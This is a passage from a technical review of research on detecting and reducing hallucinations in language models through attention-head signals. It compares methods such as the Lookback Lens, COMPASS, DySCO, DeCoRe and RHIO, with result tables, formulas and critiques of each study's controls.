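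Chuang and colleagues ran an easier and a harder test of the detector. In the easier one, GPT-4o had already divided the text into faithful and unsupported stretches, and the detector scored each stretch as a whole. In the harder one, the detector scored every run of eight tokens, and a run counted as hallucinated if it overlapped any text GPT-4o had marked as unsupported. The harder test is more realistic because nobody marks the errors while a model is writing.

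The table gives the AUROC for detectors fitted on one task and tested on the other. The hidden-state detector is a logistic regression on the model's internal vectors at layer 28. The two entailment models take only the text as input and predict whether the source supports the statement. They are the same size, but one was trained on the same examples as the Lookback Lens and the other on about 731,000 examples from other datasets.

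| Detector | Marked stretches, tested on summaries | Marked stretches, tested on answers | Eight-token runs, tested on summaries | Eight-token runs, tested on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Entailment, same training data | 0.551 | 0.710 | 0.530 | 0.649 |
| Entailment, 731,000 other examples | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

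On marked spans, the Lookback Lens and the hidden-state detector each score higher in one comparison. On eight-token spans, the Lookback Lens scores 7 to 8 points higher than the hidden-state detector, but on answers it scores only about 1 point higher than the better entailment model.

An obvious cause of the drop from about 0.84 to 0.66 is that a run of eight tokens can contain both faithful and unsupported words. The marked stretches may also have been too easy to classify. A faithful stretch could be the text before the first error, the text after the last error, or a whole correct response. Such stretches are probably longer than the errors and often start at the beginning of the response. Because the ratio depends on position, a classifier could do fairly well by detecting where in the response a stretch comes from.

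When training and test data came from the same task, the Lookback Lens scored 0.87 and 0.85 on eight-token runs, and a detector using hidden states scored at least 0.95. Those figures were probably inflated too. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) divided the same data so that no text appeared in both the training and test sets, and evaluated single tokens instead of eight-token runs. The Lookback Lens then scored 0.719 on answers and 0.744 on summaries, while a detector using hidden states from layer 24 scored 0.730 and 0.713. The two detectors performed about equally well, and neither was very accurate.

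Chuang and colleagues also moved a detector from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, which has 1,600 heads. They ran the larger model on text that the smaller one had generated, then fitted a linear map that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. With this map, the 7B detector scored 0.735 and 0.782 on marked stretches from a new task, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for detectors fitted to the 13B model directly. On eight-token runs the loss was under 2 points, but even the detectors fitted to the 13B model scored only about 0.61.

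### A signal spread over many heads

Chuang and colleagues tested which heads matter by refitting the detector with only the heads that had the largest weights, positive or negative. With ten heads, it scored 0.712 on summaries and 0.792 on answers, compared with 0.853 and 0.820 with all heads. Ten heads thus kept 60% of the full detector's margin above chance (0.5) on summaries and 91% on answers, while a hundred heads kept 93% and 97%. The middle layers were the most useful, but no group of four layers matched the full set.

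Retrieval heads are much rarer. Only 3% to 6% of heads passed Wu and colleagues' test, and masking ten of them was enough to damage answers from altered documents. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that copying is more widespread than it seemed. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so many could react to the same change in it without carrying information to the answer. Consistent with this, Matys and colleagues found that heads' attention scores were strongly correlated with one another. Also, a retrieval head must attend to the exact token being copied, while the lookback ratio is just as high for a head that attends to the wrong sentence.

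Later work suggests that a detector can do without many of the heads. Matys and colleagues usually got their best results with at least half of them, but 10% to 20% was enough for some tasks. In Gemma-2, a detector fitted on summaries and tested on answers did better with the best-correlated 10% of heads than with the full set. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) adapts the lookback ratio and keeps only the heads whose ratios differ most between correct and incorrect examples, apparently with no loss of accuracy.

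Some heads in the Lookback Lens have negative weights, so more attention to the source counts as evidence of hallucination. With only 100 of these heads, the Lens scored 0.744 on summaries and 0.730 on answers, close to the 0.754 and 0.744 it scored with 100 positive-weight heads. In one example, Llama-2 added the unsupported phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century" to an answer. During those words, the ratios of the most positive heads fell, while those of the most negative heads rose slightly. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep an answer consistent with itself and therefore need to attend to what the model has already written.

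But a negative weight doesn't show that a head attends to the source more during errors. Suppose one head's ratio rises with both faithfulness and answer length, and another's rises only with length. The classifier can cancel the effect of length by subtracting the second ratio from the first, which gives the second head a negative weight even though it carries no information about faithfulness. Matys and colleagues examined heads one at a time and found that, for most of the models and datasets, most heads gave the passage more total attention in faithful text. Heads that attend to the source more during errors may therefore be less common than the weights suggest.

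### New data and new models

Other researchers have had mixed results with the Lookback Lens. Matys and colleagues ran the published classifiers on Llama-2 with a different prompt. The classifier fitted on summaries scored 0.506 on both sets of questions, which is no better than guessing, and refitting it with the new prompt raised the score only to about 0.52. Frasca and colleagues got 0.620 with a classifier fitted on summaries and tested on answers, and 0.686 with one fitted on answers and tested on summaries.

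Matys and colleagues got more stable results from a simpler measure. They added up each head's attention to the passage and left out its attention to the rest of the prompt and to the answer. A detector using these totals, fitted on summaries, scored 0.724 and 0.660 on the two sets of questions. The Lookback Lens may therefore be less stable partly because of how it turns attention into a ratio. Matys and colleagues did not run the Lookback Lens on newer models because its code was hard to adapt, but they tried their own attention measures on Llama-3.1, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2. When transferred between tasks, these measures scored between about 0.61 and 0.85, depending on the model and the data.

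*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using RAGTruth's questions, summaries and business descriptions with six models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers fitted each detector on five models and tested it on the sixth, with no labels from that model. The Lookback Lens averaged 0.515.

In one of Bar-Shalom and colleagues' examples, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both described a restaurant as open from Monday to Sunday, although its record listed no opening hours for Monday. With heads matched by layer and number, the two models' lookback ratios at the word "Sunday" had a correlation of 0.04. Over 104 words that both models had hallucinated, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. As with retrieval heads, the numbering is arbitrary, so weights learned for one model's heads don't transfer to another's.

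Matching heads with similar average ratios before applying the classifier raised the average score only to 0.571. LEMON avoids matching. It treats the tokens as points in a network joined by attention, and processes the heads so that renumbering them within a layer doesn't change the result. It also uses the probability the model gave each token it wrote.

| Detector, tested on an unseen model | Average AUROC |
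|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens with matched heads | 0.571 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.598 |
| LEMON, token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON, attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON, both | 0.694 |

(The last two rows give the better of LEMON's two versions.) Attention patterns carry some information that is shared between models. But a network trained on token probabilities alone did almost as well as one trained on attention alone, so much of what these detectors pick up could be the model's uncertainty. The labels are also somewhat noisy. Qwen2.5-32B supplied them for three of the six models, and the researchers found that it often marked supported statements as hallucinations, especially in answers and business descriptions.

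The Lookback Lens does much better when it has labels from the model it monitors. With ten labelled examples, it scored 2.2 points lower than a version of LEMON adapted to the same examples, and with more examples the two scored about the same. The signal is evidently present in the newer models, but the Lookback Lens's weights have to be learned again for each one.

Detectors that use only the text now do better than those that use internal states. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on RAGTruth but did not include the Lookback Lens. Its best classifiers on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B scored between 0.828 and 0.880 on the three tasks. The same model, fine-tuned to evaluate the text directly, scored between 0.918 and 0.935. GPT-5.4-mini scored between 0.820 and 0.888 with no training for the task.

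Attention-based detectors take less compute than running a second model. LEMON added 6% to 8% to Llama-2-13B's generation time. But these detectors need the attention weights, which some fast implementations of attention never store.

### Low attention as a symptom

None of these results shows that low attention to the source causes hallucinations. The detectors were fitted to differences between faithful and unsupported text. Those differences could precede an error, result from it, or share a cause with it.

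A model computes its attention before it chooses the next token, so the lookback ratio at that step is the same whichever token it picks. If a model could write either "nine" or "ten" as a clinic's opening time, the ratio cannot show which one it wrote. The chosen token can affect attention only from the next step, when it is part of the input. Matys and colleagues therefore describe each token by the attention from the following step. An average over several tokens includes many such later steps, so some of what it measures may be an effect of a mistake the model has already made.

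The same kind of signal appears when a model reads an error that another model wrote. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-4.1 model write faithful and unsupported continuations of news articles, then gave them to Gemma-2 models to read. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsupported with the share of unsupported texts that the detector flags. A classifier on Gemma's hidden states scored 0.97 and 0.99 on the two news collections, and the Lookback Lens scored only 0.05 to 0.08 lower. Gemma's attention cannot have caused errors that another model wrote, so reading an unsupported sentence must be enough to produce a pattern that a detector can use. Low attention to the source could still contribute to errors when a model writes its own text.

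The Lookback Lens did far worse on stories whose last sentence contradicts something earlier, such as a bald character going for a haircut. It scored 0.48, compared with 0.75 for the hidden-state classifier. If half the endings were contradictions, flagging every ending would score 0.67. Such a contradiction uses characters and details from the story, so there is little reason to expect less attention to the source.

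Natural errors can also involve plenty of attention to the source. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that the late layers of models that describe images sometimes attended more to the image when the model named an object that wasn't there. When Llama-2-7B wrote that the restaurant was open from 17:00 to 22:00 every day, it took those times from the record, which gives them only for Friday and Saturday.

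## Do these signals make answers more faithful when they guide generation?

Guiding generation with these signals makes answers more faithful, though often by only a few percentage points. Some methods use a detector to choose between pieces of text the model has already generated. Others change the strength of particular components, or the attention itself, during generation. Changing the model's internals could reveal more about what causes hallucinations, but only some of the studies include the controls this requires.

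### Choosing between continuations

Since the lookback ratio cannot tell one candidate word from another, Chuang and colleagues used the Lookback Lens to choose between short stretches of text:

1. Llama-2-7B-Chat samples eight possible continuations of its answer, each eight tokens long.
2. The Lens averages each continuation's lookback ratios, which compare attention to the source with attention to the answer so far, and estimates how likely the continuation is to be faithful.
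3. The continuation with the highest estimate joins the answer, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The model thus generates 64 tokens for every eight it keeps. The researchers compared this method with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and with the same sampling procedure using other classifiers. They used GPT-4o to judge the XSum summaries and an automatic check to look for a correct answer in the responses to Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

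| What chooses the continuation | XSum, correct | Natural Questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy decoding) | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6% | 74.2% |
| Hidden-state classifiers, three layers | 47.5–48.9% | 73.0–73.9% |
| Entailment model, same training data | 44.1% | 72.5% |
| Entailment model, 731,000 other examples | 59.0% | 74.2% |

The hidden-state classifiers serve as a control for the sampling. On XSum they did no better than greedy decoding, so sampling eight candidates was not enough by itself, and the Lens must have selected good ones. On Natural Questions the classifiers gained 1.8 to 2.7 points, compared with 3 for the Lens. With four-token continuations, the best classifier scored 75.0% and the Lens 75.4%. Little of the gain on questions is therefore specific to attention. Chuang and colleagues don't report a test that chooses continuations at random, which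 would have shown how much sampling contributes by itself.

Even the XSum result doesn't show that low attention to the source causes errors. The procedure keeps one of eight continuations without changing how the language model attends, so it would work equally well if low attention were only a symptom. The larger entailment model did about as well by comparing the text with the source, without using the language model's attention.

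Selection also fails when none of the candidates is faithful. If each sample independently has a 30% chance of being faithful, at least one of eight will be faithful 94% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that figure falls to 8%. The method should therefore help more when the model produces a mix of faithful and unfaithful answers than when nearly all of its answers are unfaithful.

The gain on XSum also varied with the length of the continuations, from 4.2 points with four tokens to 9.6 with eight. Using the 7B model's classifier to guide Llama-2-13B produced a gain of 3.2 points, about half the gain from the larger entailment model on the same model. A classifier fitted to the 7B model's summaries did not significantly improve the 13B model's answers to questions.

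### Turning components up and down

Sun and colleagues used ReDeEP's scores to change the model's computation directly. Their method, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), computes the hallucination score $\mathcal{H}_n$ at each token. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, AARF rescales the outputs of the copying heads $A$ and the Knowledge FFNs $F$:

$$\text{Attn}^{l,h} \to \alpha_2\,\text{Attn}^{l,h} \;\text{ for } (l,h) \in A, \qquad \text{FFN}^{l} \to \beta_2\,\text{FFN}^{l} \;\text{ for } l \in F$$

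On RAGTruth, $\alpha_2$ was 5 and $\beta_2$ was 0.2. Suppose a copying head adds 1 to the score of the correct word, "nine", while a feed-forward layer adds 3 to the score of "ten". After rescaling, the head adds 5 and the layer adds 0.6, so "nine" scores higher. On the second dataset, Dolly (AC), the researchers used weaker rescaling, with $\alpha_2$ at 2 and $\beta_2$ at 0.5.

Amplifying a head helps only if it is attending to the right place. To test whether heads do, Sun and colleagues took hallucinated responses by Llama-2-7B and found the passage in the document that received the most attention during each error. GPT-4o judged that this passage could reveal the conflict with the document in 77.5% of cases, which suggests that the information is often lost after a head has attended to it. However, the prompt also gave GPT-4o the annotated error and the reason it was wrong. The study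 also didn't compare these passages with randomly chosen ones, so any passage on the same general topic might often have passed.

The evidence for AARF comes from pairwise comparisons in which GPT-4o received the question, the document and two answers, and chose the more truthful one. Sun and colleagues conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent".

This measure has several weaknesses. The prompt labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline", always in that order, and said that ties were generally not needed. If 80 of 100 pairs were equally truthful and the labels or the order led GPT-4o to choose AARF in 60% of them, AARF would lead by 48 to 32 on those pairs without being more truthful. A preference also doesn't show how many unsupported claims the winning answer contains. An answer can win by leaving out the difficult part of the question, and the prompt didn't include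 completeness or fluency as criteria.

The comparisons also don't show whether amplifying heads or weakening feed-forward layers helped. If AARF adjusts the same components that the token-level detector uses, the feed-forward layers it weakens far outnumber the heads it amplifies. Any improvement could come almost entirely from the weaker feed-forward output. Sun and colleagues don't report results for either change alone, or for randomly chosen heads.

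### A feedback loop for attention

AARF applies a fixed change whenever the score crosses a threshold. *COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) adjusts attention by an amount that depends on the estimated risk of hallucination. It measures the total share of each head's attention that goes to the source, and tracks the average, spread and trend of this share over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens. A classifier built from many small decision trees estimates the risk from these numbers. The classifier, trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an AUROC between 0.789 and 0.953, depending on the model and dataset.

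The risk then goes to a PID controller, a standard engineering device that can, for example, hold an oven at a set temperature. It responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change, though COMPASS sets the weight on the last of these to zero. If $e_t$ is the smoothed risk minus the threshold, the strength of the intervention is

$$\rho_t = 0.8\,e_t + 0.2\sum_{s \le t} e_s$$

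COMPASS keeps $\rho_t$ between 0 and 1 and limits how quickly it changes. With a threshold of 0.5 and a steady risk of 0.7, the formula gives 0.20 at the first step and 0.24 at the second. At the next token, COMPASS adds a small bonus to selected heads' raw attention scores for every source token. The bonuses stop when the controller's output returns to zero.

By default, the system selects 16 heads in each layer of the model's upper half. The selection formula favours heads that are important to the classifier and heads that already attend to the source more than others in the same layer, although Sahay and colleagues describe the aim as finding heads that underuse the source.

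The change to each head is probably small. In the main algorithm, the selected heads in a layer share $\rho_t$, so the average bonus can't exceed 1/16. A bonus of that size would raise a head's share of attention on the source from 60% to about 61.5%. One step-by-step description in the paper omits the sharing, which would allow a much larger change. Every source token gets the same bonus, so the head's relative attention to different source passages stays the same. The source also starts at the first token of the prompt, so an attention sink there would receive part of the increase.

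On RAGTruth, COMPASS reduced the hallucination rate by 3.1 percentage points in Qwen-2.5-7B, 4.2 in Llama-2-7B, 4.9 in Mistral-7B and 5.8 in Llama-2-13B. For Qwen, the reductions on three other datasets ranged from 2.8 to 5.8 points. Sahay and colleagues don't give the rates before and after, so it is unclear what share of the hallucinations COMPASS removed.

Two other measures also improved, but copying from the source improves scores on both. One is the overlap between the answer and the source. The other is the number of unsupported stretches of text per 100 tokens, which counts a stretch only if it fails a factual check and shares no sequence of three to five words with the source. This count could therefore miss intrinsic hallucinations.

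COMPASS doesn't need to run the model twice, but by default it reads the attention weights and runs the classifier at every token. Sahay and colleagues call the overhead modest but report no timings. Poor settings can make the controller switch on and off repeatedly or suppress useful heads. The paper lists randomly chosen heads, the Lookback Lens and contrastive decoding (which compares the model's predictions with those of a weaker one) as baselines but reports no results for them, so its gains don't show that choosing heads by their attention to the source matters.

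### Steering towards particular words

*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing control and also selects which parts of the source to emphasise. At each step, it runs the model up to its middle layers and averages the attention of 16 QRHeads, the retrieval heads chosen by their attention from the question to the relevant passages. It selects the most attended tokens until they cover at least 95% of this attention, then runs the whole model with extra weight on those tokens in every head. If only the right sentence is selected and its weight is doubled, a head that gave it 10% of its attention now gives it about 18%.

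The researchers compared DySCO with three alternatives. The first chose the tokens using random heads. The second used retrieval heads but kept the same tokens throughout the answer. The third, uniform scaling, made every head's attention more concentrated without selecting tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on path-following, where the model must trace a route through a long list of connections, and on two long-document tests.

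| Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Path-following, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19% | 43.4% | 61% |
| DySCO | 33% | 51.2% | 66% |
| Tokens chosen by random heads | 20% | 47.0% | 63% |
| Tokens chosen once | 23% | 47.5% | 64% |

Uniform scaling reached 25% on path-following. Retrieval heads were clearly better than random heads on that task, but random heads produced nearly half of the gain on LongBench v2. DySCO's advantage over uniform scaling can also be small. In Llama-3.1-8B, DySCO raised HotpotQA accuracy from 46% to 52%, compared with 51% for uniform scaling.

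DySCO gives better causal evidence than choosing between continuations, because it changes attention in an otherwise undamaged model and corrects some of its errors. Results on the path-following task also suggest where those errors arise. As the list grew longer, single-step accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20%. In most steps the retrieval heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5%, but the total attention on it fell sharply. Retrieval heads may therefore often find the right place but attend to it too weakly. The top 5% is a loose standard, though, since it would include 50 connections in a list of 1,000.

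These tests measure accuracy rather than hallucination. The extra partial run adds about 60% to the computation for each new token. When the input is much longer than the answer, total computation rises far less, by about 6% for an 8,000-token answer to a 128,000-token input.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Context Anchoring*, start from the idea that heads attend to the right words but write too weak a signal. They leave the attention weights alone and strengthen what each source token contributes. If $s_i$ is the raw attention score for token $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector that the head reads from it, the new vector is

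$$\tilde{v}_i = \left(1 + \gamma \ln(1 + e^{s_i})\right) v_i$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, a score of 3 increases the vector by 30%, while a score of −3 increases it by only 0.5%. Raw scores are an imperfect guide to relevance, because adding 5 to all of a head's scores would make all of these increases larger without changing the head's attention weights.

Zhao and colleagues report more faithful summaries and better agreement with the altered documents in NQ-Swap for Llama-3 8B and 70B. These results fit the idea that the signal is weak but don't establish it. They compared the method only with greedy decoding, so a similar boost to arbitrary tokens might also have helped. Strengthening the signal also changes the input to later layers, which can change where they attend.

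### When following the source makes answers worse

A method that makes a model rely more on its source can also make it rely on the wrong passage. To test this, Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to follow altered documents from NQ-Swap by adding a vector to their hidden states or removing one. They then gave the models irrelevant passages. In one example, the question is who won the 1994 US college basketball championship, but the passage names the 1996 winner. The table gives accuracy before steering and the range of changes across five steering methods.

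| Model | Altered passage, before | Change, in points | Irrelevant passage, before | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | +17 to +22 | 46% | −21 to −25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% | +21 to +27 | 25% | −17 to −24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | +8 to +15 | 22% | −14 to −18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% | +8 to +14 | 14% | −10 to −13 |

An answer counted as correct if it matched the altered passage in the first case and the true answer in the second. In two of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B, every method's losses with irrelevant passages were similar to or larger than its gains. Accuracy without any passage changed by at most 7 points, so a test of the models' memory alone would not have revealed the problem. Most methods had little effect on general knowledge and maths scores, but one cut Llama-3.1-8B's general knowledge score by 27 points. These experiments steered hidden states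 rather than attention heads, so attention steering may not have side effects of the same size.

Naturally occurring errors can also come from relying too much on retrieved text. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traced how information flowed through models given a mixture of useful and distracting passages. In many wrong answers, the retrieved text dominated and the question had too little influence. Strengthening the question's influence on how the model used the passages corrected some of these errors. Giving every passage more attention, as COMPASS does, would not address this problem.

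A model can also avoid false statements by writing less. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) reports that suppressing the 15% of heads in each layer that attended least to an image made hallucinations less common, but the descriptions also became shorter and their F1 scores fell.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports that training small additions to selected heads reduced the share of captions that named an absent object from 40% to 10%, while training random heads from the same layers made no difference. But the full method, which adds a controller to this training, also made captions much shorter. If each named object has a 13% chance of being absent, a caption that names four objects has a 43% chance of containing an error, compared with 13% for a caption that names one. Length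 may not explain the whole improvement, because the share of named objects that were absent also fell, from about 13% to 5%, but this could also happen if the shorter captions mentioned only the most obvious objects.

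## Can a model with masked retrieval heads help correct the intact one?

A model with masked retrieval heads can help correct the intact one, because the words that masking makes less likely often come from the document. Some researchers compare the two models' predictions while the intact model generates its answer, and others train a model to avoid the kind of answer the masked one gives. Both approaches improve results, but masking arbitrary heads can produce much of the same gain.

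### Subtracting the masked model's preferences

The masking experiments by Gema and colleagues were groundwork for DeCoRe, a form of contrastive decoding in which the weaker model is a masked copy of the original. DeCoRe runs the model twice at each step on the same text, once intact and once with its retrieval heads set to zero, and combines the two sets of probabilities:

$$p(w) \propto \frac{p_{\text{intact}}(w)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}(w)^{\alpha}}$$

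The strength $\alpha$ sets how much the masked model counts, and at zero it has no effect.

Suppose a document says that a clinic opens at nine, but the model remembers ten from its training. The intact model gives "ten" a probability of 0.5 and "nine" 0.4, so it would normally write "ten". The masked model gives them 0.6 and 0.1. With a strength of 1, the scores are:

- "ten": $0.5^2 / 0.6 \approx 0.42$
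- "nine": $0.4^2 / 0.1 = 1.6$

"Nine" now wins easily, although neither model ranked it first. It wins because its probability falls so far when the heads are missing.

The same arithmetic can also favor a bad word. If the intact model gives "noon" a probability of 0.01 and the masked model gives it 0.00005, "noon" scores 2 and beats both other words. Stronger contrast makes such errors more likely. Gema and colleagues tested fixed strengths on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the factual consistency of its XSum summaries rose from 47.6 with no contrast to 67.5 at a strength of 1, then fell to 31.3 at a strength of 8.

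DeCoRe's main version therefore sets the strength at each step to the entropy of the intact model's prediction:

$$\alpha = -\sum_w p_{\text{intact}}(w)\,\ln p_{\text{intact}}(w)$$

The entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several words. In the clinic example it is about 0.94, assuming one other word has the remaining 0.1. If the model gave "ten" 0.99 and "nine" 0.01, the entropy would be 0.06 and DeCoRe would hardly intervene. DeCoRe can therefore correct errors the model makes when it is unsure, but it mostly doesn't correct confident ones.

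Entropy is only a rough guide to errors. When DeCoRe answered MuSiQue questions with the passages supplied, average entropy was 0.28 for right answers and 0.33 for wrong ones. The entropy rule also had little or no advantage over a fixed strength of 1 on some tasks, scoring 66.1 against 64.9 on the altered documents of NQ-Swap and 66.1 against 67.5 on XSum.

### Removing the document instead of the heads

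Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, had already proposed a simpler comparison called context-aware decoding. The second run uses the intact model but leaves out the document. If $c$ is the document and $q$ the question, each word $y$ gets the score

$$\ln P(y \mid q, c) + \alpha\,\big[\ln P(y \mid q, c) - \ln P(y \mid q)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference $d(y)$ that ParamMute's fine-tuning uses to measure the document's effect. In one example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers two when asked how many the country has won. Subtracting the prediction made without the document weakens the outdated answer. On NQ-Swap, the method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7.

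Gema and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Context-aware decoding doesn't apply to IFEval, the test of instruction following, because IFEval's prompts contain no separate document.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Ordinary decoding | DeCoRe | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| XSum, factual consistency | 47.6 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| NQ-Open, with document | 69.7 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
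| MuSiQue with passages, direct answer | 58.8 | 62.0 | 57.9 |
| MuSiQue with passages, reasoning first | 69.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| IFEval, all instructions followed | 70.2 | 68.4 | – |

On NQ-Swap, DeCoRe gained 40% as much as context-aware decoding. In the three other models tested (Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B), it gained between 31% and 47% as much. On XSum, the two methods performed almost equally for both Llama models, and DeCoRe performed better for the other two.

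We can't infer from this comparison that retrieval heads carry about 40%, or any other specific share, of the document's influence. A masked model can still read the document through its other heads, as Llama-3-8B often did on NQ-Swap, and contrasting the intact model with it then partly works against the right word. A model that never sees the document has almost no way of guessing the altered answer. The two methods also set the strength of the contrast differently.

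Masking more heads does not close the gap either. DeCoRe scored 66.1 on NQ-Swap with 10 heads masked and 62.6 with 90 masked. The safer conclusion is that the top few heads carry enough of the document's influence to help identify its words, but other parts of the model carry some of it too.

DeCoRe did slightly better than context-aware decoding on the NQ-Open and MuSiQue questions, where the documents had not been altered. One possible reason is that context-aware decoding penalises answers the model already knew. Suppose "Paris" again has a probability of 0.95 with the document and 0.90 without it, while "Lyon", which the document also mentions, has 0.03 and 0.0005. At a strength of 1, "Paris" scores about 1.0 and "Lyon" 1.8, so context-aware decoding chooses "Lyon" even though both runs gave "Paris", the correct answer, a much higher probability. Shi and colleagues saw slightly worse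 results of this kind in two FLAN-T5 models on ordinary Natural Questions. They attribute this to the models' training on that dataset, which would also explain why the models knew the answers. *Accept or Repair* (2026) addresses the problem by repairing an initial answer only if the passage doesn't support it.

### How much of the gain comes from retrieval heads?

Gema and colleagues also ran DeCoRe with randomly chosen heads masked. On NQ-Swap, DeCoRe scored 59.7 with ten random heads masked, slightly worse than ordinary decoding. With the best number of random heads, it averaged 62.2, compared with 66.1 for ten retrieval heads. The gain on altered documents therefore depends largely on which heads are masked.

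The XSum result is much less specific to retrieval heads. With 90 heads masked, factual consistency averaged 59.0 for random heads and 66.1 for retrieval heads, so masking random heads produced over 60% of the gain from masking retrieval heads. On MuSiQue with direct answers, masking 100 random heads gave 61.8, better than the 59.8 for 100 retrieval heads and almost as good as the best retrieval-head result. Comparing the intact model with one damaged in some other way can evidently help too.

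But contrasting a model with a weaker one doesn't always help. When the researchers contrasted Llama-3-70B with the ordinary 8B model, its NQ-Swap score fell from 76.1 to 68.4 and its XSum consistency from 61.3 to 54.7. Contrasting it with a masked copy of itself instead raised the original scores to 79.8 and 65.5. A masked copy shares most of the intact model's tendencies, so subtracting its predictions cancels more of them.

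The main results also use the best number of masked heads for each task, which is 10 for NQ-Swap and IFEval but 90 for XSum. Masking 10 heads lowers the IFEval score by less than 2 points, while masking 90 lowers it by more than 10. Using one setting for every task would mean either a smaller improvement in summaries (57.5 instead of 66.1) or noticeably worse instruction following.

Contrastive decoding can also raise test scores without correcting the errors it targets. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) studied a model that answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The contrast hardly distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones. Adding the same constant to the score for every question, which only changes how readily the model says "yes", raised accuracy from 85.5% with ordinary decoding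 to 86.9% and beat all three contrastive methods tested.

That explanation doesn't fit NQ-Swap well, because a constant can't pick a particular name out of a document. It is more plausible for summaries, where a general change of style could affect the consistency score. This might partly explain why masking random heads also helped there.

*MaskCD* (2025) applied the same idea to image heads, masking about 23% of the heads in the language part of LLaVA-1.5-7B to create the worse model. Masking the same number of other heads reduced hallucinations only slightly, so the choice of heads seems to matter for images as well as text.

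### Training on the masked model's answers

Contrastive decoding needs a second run of the model for every word it writes. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, instead use the masked model mainly to produce training data. Their method, RHIO, is meant for paragraph-length answers based on several documents:

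1. Llama-3.1-70B answers 5,677 questions using the supplied documents. These are the faithful examples.
2. Llama-2-7B or 13B answers the same questions with its top 100 retrieval heads masked. These are the unfaithful examples.
3. The researchers fine-tune the Llama-2 model on both sets, with one control token marking faithful answers and another marking unfaithful ones.
4. When the finished model answers a new question, they run it once with each token and contrast the two predictions at a strength of 0.2.

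The model therefore learns to produce unfaithful answers on request, which it can use for contrast. The last step masks no heads.

The researchers tested RHIO on GroundBench, five datasets whose documents contain enough information to answer each question. A separate model checks whether the documents support each sentence of the answer.

| Average faithfulness | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
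| Fine-tuned on faithful examples only | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| RHIO without the contrast | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| RHIO | 82.4% | 83.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the unfaithful examples. The contrast adds only 2 to 3 points.

The model trained with RHIO was more faithful than Llama-3.1-70B, the larger model that wrote its faithful examples, which scored only 75.9% on the same benchmark. Learning to imitate the larger model's writing and avoid the style of the model with masked heads therefore can't explain the whole gain.

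RHIO's answers may also be safer partly because they contain less. On ELI5-WebGPT, a set of everyday questions that call for long explanations, the 7B model's answers covered 42.1% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 47.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, human reviewers of 200 answers from four systems rated the 13B model's answers both more complete than those from ordinary fine-tuning (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2) and better supported (87.5% of statements fully supported, compared with 76.8%).

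Huang and colleagues also tried other ways of making unfaithful examples. Replacing names or relationships in a faithful answer produced only marginal improvements, and asking a model to write an unfaithful answer worked less well than masking. The amount of extra training data alone therefore does not explain the gain. Examples worked better when they came from the model being trained. Masking 100 heads gave better examples than masking 50 or 150, possibly because answers become less coherent when too many heads are masked.

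None of those comparisons used a model with 100 non-retrieval heads masked. Such a model's answers would also have Llama-2's style and its kinds of mistakes. RHIO therefore shows that a damaged model's answers make useful bad examples, but not that the masked heads have to be retrieval heads.

### The same training with other heads masked

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, provide this control, although they measure performance on long texts in general rather than faithfulness. Their method, RetMask, gives nearly 300,000 user requests to the intact model and to a copy with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the intact model to prefer its own answer $y_w$ over the masked copy's answer $y_l$. For one request, direct preference optimisation, the training method used, minimises

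$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

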